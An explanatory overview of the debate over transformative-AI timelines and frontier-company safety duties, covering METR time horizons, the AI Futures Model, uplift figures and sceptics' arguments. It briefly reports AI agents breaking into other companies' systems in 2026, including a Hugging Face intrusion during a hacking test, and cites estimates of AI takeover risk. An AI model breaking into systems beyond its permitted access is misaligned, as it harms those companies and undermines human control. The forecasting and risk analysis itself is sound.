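# How soon transformative AI will arrive, and what frontier AI companies should be required to do: the debate

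## What is being forecast, and who would carry the duties

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and quote the median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. The subject has become political because a handful of companies train the most capable AI models and use those models to help build the next ones. People who expect AI to transform research, work and security within a few years mostly want stronger rules for these companies, and soon. But these views don't always go together. Someone who thinks the big changes are thirty years away may still want companies to report accidents, and someone who expects them next year may oppose any rule that would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

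### What people mean by "AI will arrive"

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists six events whose date a forecaster might be predicting, from the first system with some particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth, and says there are good reasons to care about all of them. The present debate is mostly about a few milestones.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra used roughly this definition in a 2020 forecast whose median arrival date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025). Test scores can't establish whether transformative AI has arrived, because the definition depends on how much society has changed. A model able to do most jobs could exist for years before firms, hospitals and ministries had changed enough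 to meet it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, but the exact threshold varies by writer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as systems that outperform humans on most tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defines it as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote ones. Because of this variation, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has largely stopped using the term and works with narrower milestones, which many others in the debate have adopted.

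One of these is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) places it at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, so the AI need not beat the best engineer at every task. Writing code is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments deserve scarce computing power and what to conclude from them, a skill called research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has that skill too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places its arrival roughly at the point where a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

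An SAR might still be poor at law or medicine. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Under the AI Futures Project's test, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Superintelligence is a higher level, which the Project defines as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

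Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. In the full version no human takes part, but company leaders also use the term more loosely. *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Brin was describing researchers and models working together. A headline that RSI has begun may therefore refer to a minor development or a major one. Mowshowitz grants that RSI has no single starting moment, but thinks it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest.

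The last of these is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It depends on who controls the systems and how far institutions have come to rely on them, whereas an SAR or a TED-AI is defined by its level of ability. The point could pass well before anyone notices.

Two people can accept the same forecast and still give different dates for AI's arrival, because they mean different things by "AI arrives." In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and expected superintelligence to follow about two years later. Someone who accepts his forecast would answer mid-2032 if they meant the Automated Coder, and around 2034 if they meant superintelligence.

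A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a far wider gap. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of every human occupation. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so part of the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded. The AI Futures Project takes the result as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the question.

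Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about timing even though they work from the same definition and the same model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo put his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028, and Lifland put his at mid-2030. A median also doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Lifland's December 2025 distribution ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th.

### Two measuring instruments

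The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, calculates it from over a hundred software tasks. METR first times people with the relevant expertise on the tasks. Each model then attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is $p = 1/(1+(t/h)^{\beta})$, where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t = h$. The 80% horizon is always shorter; with $\beta = 1$ it is a quarter of $h$. A 50% horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person four hours, not that the model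 works for four hours. Plotting leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates shows the trend, and a straight line means a constant doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, or a factor of 3.3 a year. The tasks are all software and research engineering, so the trend does not directly measure progress in nursing, litigation or running a ministry.

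A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI; Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Models soon get nearly everything right on any single benchmark, and the scores stop moving. An index avoids this problem by using models that have taken both older and newer tests to estimate how hard each test is, which puts weak and strong models on one scale. The points on that scale have no natural meaning, so nobody can say how many working hours ten points represent, but one can compare how fast scores rise. In an invented example from Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, an index rises by 15 points a year and then by 30, which means the rate of progress on it has doubled. Whether a change in the rate is found can depend on the choice of tests.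 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined three measures together and found that models trained to reason at length improved on them two to three times faster than other models, but it found no acceleration on a fourth measure.

### Uplift and acceleration

Uplift is how many times more productive a person or team is with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities are improving than in some earlier period. Newspapers constantly confuse the two, although the estimates for each are far apart. In informal polls in autumn 2026, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model estimated their own uplift at around 12 on average. Over roughly the same period, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining points on the AECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated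 the polls as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as a company's.

A large uplift can give a small acceleration for two reasons. First, some of the uplift is probably not real, because people overrate their own speed and use AI for extra work of little value. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the gain in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times. Second, faster coding does not speed up research proportionally. In the AI Futures Project's model, adding coders in parallel brings steeply diminishing returns, so a hundredfold increase in coding labour counts as only about a tenfold one. The experiments that need the code then have to wait for chips, and ideas get harder to find.

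Conversely, if AI assistance alone has made overall progress 1.7 times faster, the uplift must be a good deal larger than 1.7, which is why Lifland and colleagues call such an acceleration a much bigger deal than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity. Acceleration can also come from other sources, such as faster growth in computing power, so an acceleration figure alone is not enough to determine how much of the work AI is doing.

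### Who would carry the duties

A frontier company trains models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. In late 2026, everyone counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as frontier companies, and most also count SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are behind, though how far is disputed. A company can publish a safety policy without being one of the leaders, as Amazon, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 had done by February 2025, according to METR. Legislators need a definition that a court can apply, and have mostly based it on the amount of computing used to train a model, sometimes together with the developer's revenue.

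It is hard for outsiders to judge which companies count as frontier companies, because companies hold back some of their strongest models. METR's figure for Anthropic was based partly on internal models that the public has never used.

Most of the existing duties come from these policies, or safety frameworks, which companies adopt voluntarily and can revise. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous or research-automating ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model for, say, the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to withhold it until the matching protections are in place. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and first applied its third level of protection, ASL-3, in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly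 Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out at the time that the company had promised to fully define the fourth level before reaching the third, and had since revised the promise. Anthropic replied that its current policy did set out capability thresholds for the fourth level.

Some thresholds concern AI research. Anthropic's framework has one for "dramatic acceleration". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes one expert, Cotra, now at METR, as saying that the company seems to have crossed it already. According to The Random Archivist, OpenAI itself rated a new model "High" for AI self-improvement in November 2026.

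### From specialist forums to the front pages

At the start of 2023, this was an argument among a few research groups and the readers of their forums. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and newspapers around the world covered it. In September, Anthropic's framework gave companies an example of how to regulate themselves. In November, the British government hosted ministers and company heads at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. By October 2024, METR was commenting on a proposed US rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government.

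The first International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, backed by 30 countries. That October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they could not wait a year to update it. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month story, which reached readers far beyond the specialists. They had picked 2027 as the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, and much of the coverage missed the distinction. When the group pushed its dates later at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* told general readers that the "doom timeline" had slipped.

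After AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump did not. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the break-ins. On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. KSL reported the estimate in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 10 November every forecaster in Kokotajlo's group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Mother Jones soon published an explanation of the dispute that compared METR's estimate with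 new OpenAI research, which had found only a small increase in how fast OpenAI's own models were progressing on a similar measure.

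## The case for transformative AI within a few years

Most people who expect transformative AI within a few years argue that AI could greatly speed up AI research by automating it. AI models have become very good at writing software. AI researchers do nearly all of their work on computers and can test many of their ideas by running experiments that produce a score, so their job is likely to be among the first skilled jobs that AI takes over. A company could then run as many automated researchers as it has chips for, and their discoveries would improve the next generation of automated researchers. Progress that would otherwise have taken decades might then happen in a year or two, and the resulting systems could take over most other intellectual work.

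The argument depends on how much of AI research is easy to check, because models have improved most on such work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks with quick, reliable checks than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is mostly easy to check. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him comparing it to mathematics, where he says AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that in both fields a very persistent worker can find a lot that others have missed.

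### Who expects it, and how soon

Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique behind ChatGPT, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that fully automating AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. By November, he saw a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an actual takeover in the next year lower, at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), since a system able to seize power might not try. Christiano says he is speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

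Ajeya Cotra has moved further than almost anyone from her 2020 forecast, which had a median of 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes her main error to assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Her estimates of how much companies would spend on computing and how cheap it would get were close. In November 2026 she said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones. She was describing where a trend leads, not giving her own median, and she also said that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

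Company leaders give similar dates. In a September 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Dario Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. According to The Random Archivist, Sundar Pichai told investors in October that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months.

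These people have better information than outsiders, but also a commercial interest in sounding confident. Anthropic had earlier predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction precisely enough to be tested, and judges it unlikely to come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues give insiders' predictions a little weight because if nobody inside the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be good evidence that they couldn't. The fact that some insiders do think so is therefore slight evidence that they can.

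Mowshowitz accepts the argument, yet puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If companies don't slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now overreact by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

There are also fewer independent opinions than names. Christiano and Cotra are married, and Cotra works at METR, whose report on Anthropic was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecast.

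### From a story to a model

The AI Futures Project has worked out the case in most detail. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the forecast "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits it with getting the broad course of the following years right, but lists misses, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also helped to write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge. After writing the 2021 forecast, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and set up the Project to produce a sequel.

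In that sequel, AI 2027, agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research considerably, AI passes human level around mid-year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The scenario includes only one of the possible outcomes at each step, so the whole is far less likely than any of its parts. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the Project gave maybe a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that its fictional AIs adopt.

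The Project published numerical models alongside the story. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, argued that they were much less rigorous than the Project claimed. Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded a few mistakes and offered titotal a $500 bounty, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In December 2025 the Project replaced these models with the AI Futures Model.

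### How the AI Futures Model works

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which combines training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI, with the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that halves the calculation needed to reach a given ability has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Effective compute is $E = C \times S$, where $C$ is the physical compute and $S$ is how many times more efficiently the software uses it than in some base year. In the Epoch AI figures that Astral Codex Ten cites, $C$ grows 3.6-fold a year and $S$ 3.0-fold, so $E$ grows nearly elevenfold.

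The simulation then runs in a loop. Human engineers and AI agents supply coding labour, which helps researchers improve the software. Better software raises effective compute, which makes the AI agents more capable, so they supply more coding labour. At some level of effective compute, the AI qualifies as an Automated Coder. Nobody knows what that level is, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set it in three ways.

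**Time horizon.** The forecaster guesses how long a task an Automated Coder could complete, then extends METR's trend to that length. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. But it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will take less time than the one before. According to a critique reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, changing the model's parameter for this could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

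**Coding uplift.** This is the method the Project likes best. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all, so the forecasters track uplift minus one and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. If $u_0$ is the uplift today, $u_{AC}$ the uplift at the Automated Coder and $d$ the doubling time, the wait is

$$T = d \,\log_2 \frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}.$$

In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The estimate assumed that uplift was 2 at the time and would be 20 at the Automated Coder, and that the amount above 1 doubled every five months. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The starting uplift has a fairly small effect on the date. Even Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would delay it only to spring 2030. The doubling time matters more. Surveys of Anthropic employees implied a doubling time of about two months. The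 forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model in the surveys was unusually strong, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

A reader of the August post objected that a company can dismiss its programmers only if AI can work without them, so evidence that AI can work independently should count for much more than evidence that it makes programmers faster. The full model partly addresses this objection by treating automation as a range of increasingly difficult tasks, all of which AI can eventually do. But the forecasters still have to infer the hardest part of that range from how AI affects human productivity now.

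The Project's revenue method fits a curve relating a leading company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in score. The forecasters then guess what a company's revenue would be when it reaches the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

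Each forecaster weights the methods and then adjusts the result by judgement. The three methods produced surprisingly similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. This agreement may be weak evidence, however, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

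### Later, then sooner

The forecasts have moved in both directions. When AI 2027 came out, its model put the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, at December 2028. Lifland distrusted the model and predicted 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to help less before full automation. During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again.

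| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's | Halstead's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came mainly from METR's data. New models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. By August Lifland had returned to roughly the date he gave in 2025. He was still very uncertain, giving a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would come after April 2030.

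The Project also compares AI 2027 with actual events. In April 2026 it judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August at 70–90%. It estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by dividing the 1.75 years between the story's publication and the start of 2027 by the pace. At 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

The average depends heavily on which predictions it includes. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift, which is closer to the story's subject, was only 17% of the prediction. The Project's side pointed out in reply that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded what the story predicted. The August grade isn't quite comparable with the April one, because the Project had dropped some older predictions from the calculation. Its forecasters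 also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, as the story predicted it would, and the leading American companies were less secure than their fictional counterpart. The story's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind held up well.

### The November 2026 revision

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI's 80% share of the increase would have raised it to 1.8. Using METR's less rounded estimate of 1.9 for the new pace gives $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$. Multiplying the effects of the different causes, instead of adding them, gives $2^{0.8} = 1.74$.

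METR would not have been surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI accounts for the same 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is between about 1.2 and 2.6 times. The low end would not have been surprising, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

A figure of 1.7 was a shock to the Project. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. It put the world five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure, although in August the Project had judged events to be running behind the story overall. The forecasters responded with several quick extrapolations to the Superhuman AI Researcher:

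| Method | What it extends | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | People's own estimates of their uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
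| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The filtered model gives a later date if the simulated futures must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, since that implies slower growth. The forecasters' overall forecast was a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. This was a very large change for Lifland, who in August had expected even the easier Automated Coder only in 2030.

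All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The Project made that condition explicit in August, after finding that some of its forecasters had been assuming it and others perhaps had not, so forecasts from before then are not strictly comparable with later ones. The same November post calls for an industry-wide pause, so it predicts something that it also urges companies to prevent. If companies do slow down, a late arrival won't show that the forecast was wrong.

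### How much rests on one report

Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their revision, but outsiders can't fully check the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the company had withheld exactly what was driving the speed-up because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

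The extrapolations are also less independent than a table of six methods suggests. METR's estimate, the automation graph and much of the evidence on uplift all come from inside Anthropic, but OpenAI's November research found only a small increase in pace. Anthropic may be ahead, or the two companies' measures may differ in a way outsiders can't see. Either way, evidence from one company is weak support for predicting when a change will happen across the whole industry.

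There is a statistical problem too. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the world has changed faster than the model allowed or the observation is wrong. Suppose that METR would produce an estimate this high 70% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Starting from 4%, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.7}{0.04 \times 0.7 + 0.96 \times 0.1} \approx 0.23.$$

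If false alarms happened only 2% of the time, the answer would be 59%. These error rates are invented, and the forecasters had other evidence, including an estimate of at least 1.5 that Anthropic had published weeks earlier. But the filtered model leaves out this step. It assumes the 1.7 is correct and keeps the unusual simulated futures that match it.

The 80% share is another weak point, since METR offered it as a guess. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic probably also gained from more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training its final models. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for only half of the increase, the speed-up due to AI would be a factor of 1.5.

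Lifland and colleagues considered whether their own model had missed because of wrong parameters or wrong structure, but reached no strong conclusion. The December 2025 revision is an obvious possible cause, because it had lowered expectations for the kind of early AI help that METR then reported. Some weaknesses were already visible in August, when Halstead noted that the model's input data had not been updated since December and that the model left out direct tests of research taste. Preliminary results on those tests put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts.

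Without METR's report, the case for 2027 would weaken much more than the case for "a few years", which is also supported by earlier forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was already November 2027. Clark's probabilities date from May, and Christiano's "several months to several years" from September. When the report appeared, Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, and told those who changed theirs a lot that they should have done so months earlier.

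Even a correct forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher would not settle when transformative AI arrives. Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They doubt that transformative AI would soon follow, because skill in other fields may depend on real-world data that companies can gather only slowly. METR studied progress inside an AI company, so its findings have no bearing on that doubt. The Project's forecasters rely partly on judgement to estimate how long this step would take. In August, Lifland shortened the model's estimate, expecting AI to speed up chip design and production as well, while Halstead gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make the step last at least six months.

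## The case for a slower path

People who expect a slower path disagree with the fast forecasts for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect models to keep improving but think they will take decades to transform the economy. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of large language models, doubt that such models can reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the present methods work but are becoming too expensive to scale up at the same pace.

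The word "sceptic" obscures these differences, and Narayanan rejects it. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he agreed in one sense with people who say AGI has arrived, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy once everything around them has changed. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, both expect rapid progress, with AI helping to build AI, but no runaway acceleration.

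### Inventing a technology and adopting it

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun even in software, which adopted AI early. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, pair each stage with its own kind of evidence.

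| Stage | Example in software | What slows it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Skills that are hard to check, such as creativity | Benchmarks |
| Products | Coding agents | Poor reliability, links to existing systems | Uplift studies |
| Early adoption | Programmers learning to supervise agents | The time people take to learn | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Firms writing their own software instead of buying it | Organisations, laws and habits | Economic indicators |

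Their main example of adaptation is electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and kept the belts and gears that carried power around the building, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, in which power went wherever a machine needed it and the factory was laid out to suit the assembly line. Owners also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and legislators had to write new labour laws.

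Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly copying the doctors' diagnoses.

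Narayanan's team has tried to measure reliability separately from ability. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm could safely give it those tasks. It might instead fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which would make it much less useful. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between these cases. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

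He also doubts that faster coding makes programmers dispensable. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI cut the coding time to zero and changed nothing else, the job would take two thirds as long, a 1.5-fold speed-up. That is within the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work that METR's survey respondents reported. But this limit no longer applies if AI can also do the other two thirds, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project expects of its Automated Coder.

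Adoption figures give the slow view some support. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies a 25% gain during the hours of use. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

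Anecdotes from late 2026 also suggest that use is shallow. Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, quotes Samuel Hammond as saying that about 50% of the 500 largest American companies have adopted AI, but that their spending on it is very low. A large European logistics firm told the head of the freight company Flexport that it couldn't use AI because of German works councils. Still, if the Census figure keeps rising at its recent pace, half of American firms will be using AI in under five years. The slow view then holds only if most of the delay comes after that, while firms reorganise their work.

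News about models is a weak test of this theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns readers against becoming more confident in the theory after a disappointing release or less confident after a breakthrough. Some of their predictions can be tested, though. They say the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

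The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that donating isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

People who predicted sudden change have an uneven record too. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls that a man now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected almost no radiologists to be left within five years, but there are more of them now. Young workers may be having a harder time, though. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds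 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Those who expect fast progress reply that AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that in AI 2027 a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers depend on feedback from real use. Second Thoughts compares AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, with Waymo's driverless cars, which had to learn from real roads. If improving AI is more like learning chess, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't hold it back much.

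Narayanan accepts that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement soon, but thinks it could amount to little more than an automated search for better settings. He thinks even a much stronger version would not automatically bring superintelligence or transform the economy. A cure for a disease, for example, may still need clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people. He is slightly more guarded than he was in 2025, when he and Kapoor said that their theory would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In the keynote he called the theory correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

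The theory is weaker on danger than on economics. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that AI would not be a normal technology even if its effects were gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor write that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened during a test of the agents' hacking ability and did not depend on customers adopting anything.

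### What today's models may lack

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal sense of how things behave that lets a person predict the effects of an action before taking it. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because they already know how objects move. He thinks text leaves out most of this knowledge. He proposes training systems on video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next in abstract terms instead of pixel by pixel. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company based on this approach, so he too has a commercial interest in his forecast. In September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy, he still thought language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

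One of LeCun's earlier predictions failed quickly. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, chatbots could correctly say that it does. LeCun can fairly reply that describing the physical world is easier than acting in it, and robots will be a better test of his view than chatbots.

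He has also argued that a model's mistakes accumulate. If a model goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step and never recovers, it completes $n$ steps correctly with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

A model that makes an error on 1% of steps and never recovers would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. With a 0.1% error rate, it would finish about 90% of the time. The assumption that models never recover has become less realistic, since coding agents now run tests, notice some of their mistakes and try again.

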